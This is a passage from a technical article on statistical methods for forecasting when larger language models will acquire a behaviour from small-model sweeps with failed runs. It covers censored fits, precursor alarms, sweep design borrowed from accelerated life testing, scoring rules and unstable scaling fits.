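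The need for many correct steps, the usual explanation for a jump, doesn't account for this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows their formula, combining steps bends the curve the other way, because the hardest steps eventually limit progress. They suggest instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for a task and that a different one becomes dominant as models grow. If so, the trend in small models reflects a mechanism that the large model no longer relies on. They tested this idea only by showing that it fits the curves better.

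The same sampling could turn a failed run's lower bound into an estimate of how many training steps it needs to acquire the behaviour. Suppose the criterion is a 50 per cent success rate, and a run at 0.1 billion parameters succeeds on 0.34 per cent of samples at 5,000 steps and 10 per cent at 10,000. If the formula also holds with training steps in place of model size, the run will reach 50 per cent at about 25,000 steps. This estimate is much more useful than "above 10,000", but it relies on two measurements and an untested formula.

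Sampling also has practical limits. Guessing already scores 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, which hides small improvements, so Hu and colleagues restrict the method to tasks where guessing scores zero. Rarer successes also take more samples to detect. If the model has not yet learned the right attention pattern, as in the failed seeds that Baherwani and colleagues describe, there may be no gradual rise to extrapolate.

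### Task loss and partial solutions

Measuring a model's loss on a correct solution, meaning how well it predicts each token, takes less compute than sampling because it needs only a single pass through the model. This loss can fall long before the model solves anything itself. A forecast of accuracy then needs two fits, one from model size or compute to task loss and another from task loss to accuracy.

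Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a family of open models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they fitted both steps to the smaller models, the forecast accuracy for the larger ones stayed close to zero and was off by 16 to 24 percentage points. The second step was fitted only to near-zero accuracies, which were not enough to estimate how low the loss must be before accuracy rises.

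Held (2026), who used this method on the same models, avoided this problem by fitting the second step to stronger models from outside the family. This can work for a small developer, but a developer training the most capable model has no stronger models to use. Extrapolating a smoothly improving measure predicts only that measure's later values, and linking it to the behaviour requires models that already show the behaviour.

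The text used to measure loss also matters. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the models' true order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A combination of measures on expert solutions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top guesses, reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit.

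In a separate test, Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy later in training over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. But they chose and weighted the measures for their rankings using models' known scores on other benchmarks. It is unclear which weights to use for a behaviour unlike anything that models already do.

Van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the task easier until small models can do it. They show the model part of a worked solution, hide some of its words, or mix the model's predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. They fit

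accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the logarithm of model size or compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. F, L and A set the floor and ceiling, and the βs are constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast without help. The formula treats extra help like extra size, so a small model's successes with help can show how a larger one will do without it.

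With hints from a stronger model, a fit to only the Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP predicted the accuracy of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 percentage points. The true accuracy was 25.9 per cent, and a curve fitted to scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. They also worked better than giving models several attempts at each question, which resembles PassUntil.

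The thousandfold range in compute is impressive, but Delphi is the only family in the study that its developers built as a scaling ladder, with the same recipe at every size. Using a single seed at each compute budget raised the average error on Delphi from 3.3 points to 10.2. In another test, on Qwen2.5 models, mixing in a stronger model's predictions made some smaller models score higher than larger ones. This ruined the forecast until van Adrichem and colleagues rescaled the predictions.

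All three kinds of hint need correct solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not test them on safety evaluations. For dangerous chemistry, a hint would be part of a working procedure, so an assessor would have to create and protect hazardous information to make the forecast.

### Moving the point of emergence by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives small models successes by changing the models rather than the test. The more data Snell and colleagues used, the further it moved the point of emergence towards less capable models. They measure a model's capability by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model improves, and describe its score on a task as

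score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at the floor, B, until the loss falls below E, and then rises in a straight line. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here A, k, α and C are constants that Snell and colleagues fit to models trained on different amounts of data. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which they expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning.

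The researchers fitted checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to check the forecasts. A forecast succeeded if it came within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true point. All four forecasts succeeded when the researchers used every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict.

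| Task | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

Forecasts from earlier checkpoints fell outside the 0.1-nat limit, and on GSM8K one failed forecast lay between two successful ones. Snell and colleagues contrast their range with the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but OpenAI's range applied to abilities on which the smaller models already scored above chance.

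They also predicted at what size models would acquire the ability on a harder programming benchmark, on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. Their estimate was about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because it would require a larger model trained on the same data.

Snell and colleagues optionally included the small models' near-random scores without fine-tuning in the fit, as evidence that emergence "has not happened yet". These scores resemble right-censored costs. Including them made little difference to accuracy, as with the four failures at 0.1 billion parameters in the invented sweep. The successes after fine-tuning provided nearly all the information.

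If a sweep already measures how many fine-tuning examples a model needs before it shows the behaviour, a researcher can use the same law to estimate that number. A model with loss L begins to show the behaviour once D is large enough for E to exceed L. But this does not help at a size where even the largest data set produces no success. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already had, so it is hard to say which other training methods would follow the same law.

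### Warning signs inside a run

A precursor measure may also show how close a particular run is to acquiring a behaviour. Howe has tested this more thoroughly than most, using the ability to continue a repeated sequence as the behaviour. This ability requires two attention heads, and Howe used the one that attends to the previous token as the precursor because it usually forms first.

Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers, differing only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. They acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An alarm went off when a model's score for the previous-token head reached 0.10, and the models acquired the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before acquisition, about 15 per cent of the time to acquisition.

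A rule based on training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it happened. Howe therefore argues that a study of warning signs should always report the lead as well as the correlation.

Howe also trained control runs that could never acquire the ability. Ten used the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism. None set off the alarm. Howe then used a rule fixed in advance to forecast the acquisition time for new seeds on a wider model and on a new language. The forecast intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs on the wider model and 9 of 10 on the new language.

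These controls were too easy, because attending to the previous token was useful only when the language contained repetition. Howe therefore changed the language so that the previous token helped to predict the next one in any passage. The alarm then went off in all 10 blocked runs, although none of them could acquire the ability. In a scaling sweep, a researcher relying on this alarm would have wrongly concluded that these runs only needed more training.

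Howe fixed the problem by making the alarm depend on both the previous-token score and an early sign of copying at the same check. This combined alarm never went off in the 10 blocked runs, and in the 10 successful ones it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared. Howe could tell that the simpler alarm was unreliable only because of the altered language.

The lead in steps also depended on the learning rate, and halving the rate made it 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, acquisition came at roughly 1.19 times the alarm time. Howe noticed this ratio only after seeing the data, but then tested it at a new learning rate. All five results fell within the forecast interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time.

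If the ratio held in the invented sweep, it would help little with the failed runs. The one closest to success needs 12,600 steps, so its alarm would come at about step 10,600, after the 10,000-step budget had run out. The other five would not set off the alarm either. A lead of 16 per cent is useful for watching one expensive run, but it is rarely enough to estimate how many steps a run would have needed if it stopped far short of success.

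Howe's paper is a single-author preprint about one ability in small models, and its forecasts only cover later points in the same run. Howe calls forecasting across model sizes a separate problem. A large developer would also lack most of the evidence behind these forecasts, since it usually has only one full-size run and no blocked version. For most worrying abilities, nobody has identified a precursor.

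Some precursors also measure how far a run still has to go. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, track V, the sum of the squared parameters, which shrinks under weight decay after a network has memorised its training examples. They predict that the network will generalise after a delay of about

log(V at memorisation / V*) / (2κηλ)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, V* is the value at which networks generalise, and κ is a correction for the training algorithm. They estimated κ and V* from one experimental setting and predicted 26 runs in other settings, whose delays spanned a factor of 41. The average error was 17.7 per cent.

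This precursor also helps show whether a run needs more steps or would never learn. When Truong and colleagues froze V or removed weight decay after memorisation, none of the six networks generalised, whereas all three networks left alone did. So if V has stopped shrinking while still well above V*, more steps will probably not help.

But the rule may fail when the training recipe changes. In Howe's own grokking experiments, some changes to training caused networks to generalise at parameter norms where ordinary runs never did, and forecasts based on the norm did not predict this in advance. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, κ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across four small architectures, so a value estimated on one can be wrong by a factor of two on another.

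### When a small-model trend may be extrapolated

A researcher can extrapolate a cost curve with some confidence if several model sizes have successful runs, including the largest sizes in the sweep. Two sizes are enough to fit a line, but checking whether the curve bends requires at least three. Failures at smaller sizes then help estimate the slope. In the full invented sweep, four of the five sizes have successes, so a forecast is possible, although the data can't rule out a change beyond 10 billion parameters.

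If a precursor measure replaces missing values, it must rise above its floor at the model sizes in the fit, and the researcher needs evidence of how it relates to the behaviour in models that have acquired it. Blocked runs, where the behaviour is impossible, are the best way to check that the measure doesn't rise anyway. The researcher also needs some reason to think the large model will use the same internal mechanism, because they can't tell from a smooth precursor whether another mechanism will take over.

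The models also have to be well tuned at every size. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws at 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Settings copied from a large model could therefore make small models fail for a reason that doesn't apply to the large one.

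Finally, the forecast shouldn't extend much further than the method has been tested. So far, tests have covered extrapolations to 1.6 times the model size with PassUntil, about two to four times the compute with fine-tuning, and a thousand times the compute with hints, on one family of models. The invented forecast extends the size range tenfold.

If no run has succeeded and no precursor has changed, the researcher can report only the bound. In the failures-only example, the bound is that none of eight runs at up to 0.32 billion parameters acquired the behaviour within 5,000 steps. This is not evidence that a 100-billion-parameter model would need a long time to acquire it.

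## Planning the sweep and checking its forecast

A forecaster who ends up with only a bound may have spent compute on the wrong runs. In the invented sweep, most of the compute goes to runs that have already succeeded. Training all twenty runs for 10,000 steps takes as much compute as 58 full-length runs at 1 billion parameters. If the researcher stops each run once it acquires the behaviour, the total falls to the equivalent of about 6 such runs, because the largest models succeed within a few hundred steps. Stopping after a success doesn't bias the fit, since the event has already happened. A few runs should still continue, so that the researcher can check whether the behaviour lasts.

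### Dividing compute among sizes, seeds and budgets

With early stopping, a successful run in this sweep uses about the same compute at every size, but runs at some sizes help the fit much more than others. At 0.32 billion parameters, where half the runs fail, a run gives about 82 per cent as much information about the typical amount of training needed to acquire the behaviour as a run that is certain to succeed. At 0.1 billion, where nearly every run fails, the figure is 8 per cent. Raising the budget at 0.1 billion to 31,600 steps increases this to 82 per cent and takes about 2.6 times the compute.

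Engineers face a similar choice in accelerated life tests, in which they put components under extreme stress to make them fail sooner, then extrapolate to normal stress. In *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests*, McGrath and Burke (2025) searched for the best plans by simulation. For each candidate plan, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets with right-censored lifetimes, fitted a model to each, and measured the error in the predicted median.

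When log lifetime was a straight line in stress, the best plan for 100 units used only two stress levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, with normal stress at 0.05, it put 82 units at 0.2 and 18 at 0.9. A level of 0.1 would have been closer to normal stress, but about 95 per cent of units there would have outlasted the test. When the relationship was curved, the best plan added a third level between these two. Moving up to five units from one level to another made no clear difference, so the allocation doesn't have to be exact.

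For a straight line and two model sizes, the forecast is most precise when the number of runs at each size is proportional to

d / √(i × k)

where d is the distance from the target to the other size on the logarithmic axis, i is the information per run, and k is the compute per run. The size closer to the target therefore usually gets more runs. For a target of 100 billion parameters, the invented sweep should have about twelve runs at 10 billion and six at 0.32 billion. These use roughly the same compute as the original twenty with early stopping, and they narrow the 95 per cent interval for the median from 14–72 steps to 18–56.

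However, this plan can't reveal a bend in the scaling trend, because it uses only two model sizes, and it doesn't test whether the smallest models would ever learn the behaviour. The next plan does both. Compute is given in units of one full-length run of a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Size (billions) | Runs | Budget (steps) | Expected compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 31,600 | 1.04 |
| 0.32 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.04 |
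| 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 2.88 |

The interval is 18 to 57 steps, almost the same as with two sizes. If all four long runs at 0.1 billion fail, the odds shift by a factor of 16 towards permanent failure. If some succeed, they help to estimate the slope. The two runs at 1 billion are a rough check for a bend.

Estimating the success rate at 0.32 billion takes more seeds. If ten of twenty runs succeed, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is 27 to 73 per cent, compared with 7 to 93 per cent for two successes in four runs. But those twenty runs would use nearly as much compute as the whole plan. In the titanium fatigue tests that Meeker and colleagues review, engineers also used more specimens where they expected a smaller share to break, assigning 37 of 72 to the lowest stress. Meeker and colleagues also recommend assigning specimens to test conditions at random, and a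 researcher can likewise assign runs to machines at random.

### What carries over from life tests

Life-test plans and scaling sweeps can use the same censored regression, and in both the researcher can fix the budget in advance. But McGrath and Burke assume that every unit eventually fails and that all units cost the same and get the same test time. A sweep may include runs that never learn, and it can give small models longer budgets. Compute per run is equal across sizes here only because the slope is −1. If steps fell with the square root of model size, a successful run at 10 billion parameters would take 5.6 times as much compute as one at 0.32 billion, so the best plan would include fewer runs at 10 billion.

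In accelerated life testing, the target is normal stress, where components last longest. The test levels closest to the target therefore have the most censoring, so the engineer has to compromise between testing near the target and observing enough failures. A sweep avoids this compromise when larger models learn faster, because the largest size the budget allows is both closest to the target and least censored. If larger models need more steps, the compromise applies to sweeps too.

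Planning also requires a guess at where runs begin to fail, because the best model sizes depend on it. McGrath and Burke get their starting values from a preliminary test. Lu, Lee and Hong (2018), in *Bayesian Sequential Design Based on Dual Objectives for Accelerated Life Tests*, instead propose testing in stages, using early tests to estimate the statistical model's parameters and later ones to make the forecast more precise. A researcher could start with two seeds at each size, fit a line, and use it to place the remaining runs. This is valid if every run stays in the final fit and nobody stops a run early for looking slow.

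Some methods do stop runs for that reason. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) saves compute by pruning runs and extrapolating their learning curves with a second statistical model. Smaller budgets make the curves shorter and the extrapolations less certain. Pruning may suit a fit to the best loss at each level of compute, where poor runs matter little, but not a fit to the compute needed to acquire a behaviour.

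### Testing the forecast on a larger model

A researcher can test the forecasting method on a harmless behaviour instead of the dangerous one:

1. Choose a stand-in, such as answering in an invented code, that no model shows at the start. Some of the smallest models should fail to acquire it within the budget, or the test won't involve any censoring.
2. Run the sweep on smaller open models and fit the curve.
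3. Write down the forecast, including its range, the criterion, the budget and the checkpoints, and give it to someone else or publish it.
4. Train a larger open model that played no part in the fit, using the same recipe and several seeds.

Suppose the held-out model in the invented example has 32 billion parameters. The censored fit predicts a median of 100 steps, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 183. Individual seeds also vary around the median, so the 95 per cent range for one run is wider, from about 31 to 321 steps. Checking every 100 steps would be too coarse, because half the runs should succeed before the first check. Checking every 10 steps at first, with a budget of 1,000 steps, would work much better.

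A result inside the range supports extending the line to 32 billion parameters. It also counts against some alternatives, such as the number of steps needed falling up to 10 billion parameters and then rising at the same rate. In that case, the held-out model would typically need 1,000 steps, and a run would land inside the range only about 1 per cent of the time.

But a success like this barely distinguishes between ways of treating failures. The fit that drops them predicts 119 steps, and the fit that treats them as succeeding at the budget limit predicts 162, both well inside the range. It takes about five seeds to separate a true median of 100 from 162 by two standard errors, and about 33 to separate it from 119.

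A single result outside the range can be bad luck, since one run in twenty should miss even if the forecast is right. With four seeds, the geometric mean of the number of steps needed to learn the behaviour should be between 46 and 219. A lower mean indicates that the larger model learns sooner than forecast, which is the more worrying error for a dangerous behaviour. A higher mean could indicate that the curve has flattened or turned upwards, or that the recipe suits the larger model badly.

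A censored result can also count against the forecast. Under the fitted line, the chance that a run still lacks the behaviour after 1,000 steps is below one in a thousand. Such a run is therefore strong evidence against the forecast, even though it doesn't show how many more steps the model needed or whether it would ever have learned. Failure after only 200 steps would mean little, because the forecast gives it a 12 per cent chance. The step limit for a held-out test should therefore be well above the top of the predicted range.

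After the test, the held-out runs can be added to the fit. If four runs at 32 billion parameters average 100 steps, the interval for the median at 100 billion narrows from 14–72 steps to about 19–53. Including them from the start would have given the same precision but left no runs to test the forecast against.

A forecast that works for a stand-in may still fail for the behaviour of concern. A model may learn an invented code from any examples, while dangerous chemistry may also depend on knowledge that small models lack, or on overcoming earlier safety training. The large model may also come from another developer and be trained on different data. Several stand-ins of varying difficulty, chosen before anyone sees the results, would be better evidence than one, especially if some require the model to unlearn a trained refusal of something harmless.

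### Scoring forecasts when some runs fail

After several tests, a researcher may want to score forecasters or methods to compare them. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A rule that is proper for fully observed data may no longer be proper when some of the data are censored.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome before scoring it. With a fixed budget, all the probability the forecast assigns to later times is combined into one outcome, "not yet by the budget". Summed over the runs, the logarithmic score (lower is better) is then the negative of the censored log-likelihood already used to fit the cost curve.

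A check of the forecast must count the failed runs. For example, two of the four runs at 0.32 billion parameters fail. One forecaster predicts the true median of 10,000 steps and another predicts 6,310, both with a scatter of 0.22 in log10 steps.

| How the failures enter the score | Median of 10,000 steps | Median of 6,310 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | −0.16 | −0.98 |
| As successes at 10,000 steps | −1.35 | −1.35 |
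| As censored runs | 1.23 | 2.43 |

Scoring only the successful runs makes the wrong forecast look much better. Those runs were selected for being fast, so the score favours the forecast that best predicts fast runs, and it never penalises a forecast for expecting every run to succeed. Recording the failures as successes at the budget makes the two forecasts tie, and only the censored score ranks the right one higher.

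A Brier score is easier to explain to people who don't use densities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability of success by a chosen step and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At 10,000 steps, the first forecaster gave a probability of 50 per cent and the second about 82 per cent. Their average Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.35, so the first forecaster again does better.

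Jonkers and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier type that fills in the missing information using the forecast under evaluation. They simulated four patterns of censoring and scored the true distribution and four wrong ones under each. Their own scores always ranked the true distribution first. The earlier logarithmic score ranked it second in three of the four simulations, and three of the other earlier scores ranked it last in the simulation that included forecasts built to exploit them.

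Their general method needs an estimate of when censoring happens, but a sweep with budgets fixed in advance doesn't need one. Their paper leaves a general treatment of interval censoring to future work. If the researcher fixes the checkpoints beforehand, a simple solution is to score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the interval in which the run succeeded.

A forecast can be scored only up to the end of the training budget. If the budget is 10,000 steps, two forecasters who agree up to that point will get the same score, even if one expects the remaining runs to succeed by step 20,000 and the other expects them never to succeed. Their scores can differ only after someone trains the runs for longer.

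### How unstable scaling fits can be

A fit that matches its data well can still forecast badly, and good evidence of this comes from scaling laws for loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the usual procedure, which fits a formula by local searches from many starting points and keeps the best result. They fitted artificial data and found two curves whose fitting errors were within 1 per cent of the minimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

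Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published sets of training runs. Among curves that fitted at least as well as the standard result, predictions differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arose because the standard search missed the best fit, leaving errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. They therefore recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits, and they give an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds on that range.

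The straight-line censored fit avoids the search problem when enough runs succeed, because its likelihood then has a single peak. Different formulas can still fit almost equally well, as the ones with and without a threshold did on the invented sweep.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows how adding parameters can help and then hurt. Zhao and Ren fitted the loss of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, then predicted the loss of three larger models, up to 12 billion.

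| Curve | Average error on the small models | Average error on the held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, two parameters | 4.7% | 21.98% |
| Power law with a floor, three parameters | 2.7% | 5.89% |
| Five parameters | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The curve that best fit the small models gave the worst forecast. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on data with duplicates removed, the held-out errors were 22.13, 10.22 and 23.3 per cent, so the order was the same.

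The number of steps a model needs to acquire the behaviour may also have a floor. Many training recipes begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, and a warm-up of 100 steps could prevent any model from acquiring the behaviour in 32 steps. The invented forecast of 32 steps assumes that the number keeps falling as models get larger.

The choice of runs also affects the fitted exponent. Zhao and Ren reanalysed 245 runs from the Chinchilla study, which estimated how the best model size grows with compute. Fitting the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters gave an exponent of 0.67. Removing 16 of those runs with high loss lowered it to 0.56, and fitting a different curve to the remaining runs gave 0.53. A fit that also included the larger models gave 0.48. For a hundredfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.67 implies a model about 22 times larger, and 0.48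 implies one about 9 times larger.

Zhao and Ren advise widening the ratio between the smallest and largest models instead of adding checkpoints within a narrow range. Their results concern loss, so the percentages don't transfer to the amount of training needed to acquire a behaviour, but the advice is consistent with the plans above, which put most runs near the ends of the size range.

*Skaling* (2026) is a good example of a larger held-out test. It fits several laws to runs that used little compute and tests them on 112 that used a lot. The paper's own formula has an average error of 0.60 per cent, 3.9 times smaller than the standard Chinchilla formula's. It also reports errors separately for models trained on too little data for their size, about the right amount, and too much. The Chinchilla formula did worst on models with about the right amount, where its error was 3.47 per cent,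 and the overall average doesn't show this. A sweep should likewise report its errors separately by model size.

Even if the formula is right, uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to its logarithmic distance from the data, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. In the invented sweep, the median is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way at 10 billion parameters, 2.3 at 100 billion and 3.5 at 1,000 billion. The same work recommends holding out some sizes and repeating seeds, then checking the errors for trends, which can reveal a changing slope before anyone relies on the fit. Lourie and colleagues cite a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models.

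### What to ask of a published fit

A reader can't judge a forecast from its slope and a plot of the successful runs. The minimum is short enough for one table, filled in here for the original invented sweep:

| What to report | Invented sweep |
|---|---|
| Failures at each size | 4 of 4 at 0.1 billion; 2 of 4 at 0.32 billion; 0 of 12 at larger sizes |
| Budget | 10,000 steps at every size, fixed in advance |
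| Reasons for stopping without success | Budget reached in all six cases |
| Forecast if failures are only slow | 32 steps at 100 billion (95% interval for the median: 14 to 72) |
| Forecast if models below 0.2 billion never learn | 59 steps |
| Distance extrapolated | 10 times the largest size tested |
| Range of sizes with successes | 0.32 to 10 billion, a factor of 32 |

Reporting at least two models of failure matters most when their forecasts disagree. If the paper gives only one, the reader should ask for the lower and upper bounds for every run, including any the researchers excluded, and fit a second model to them.
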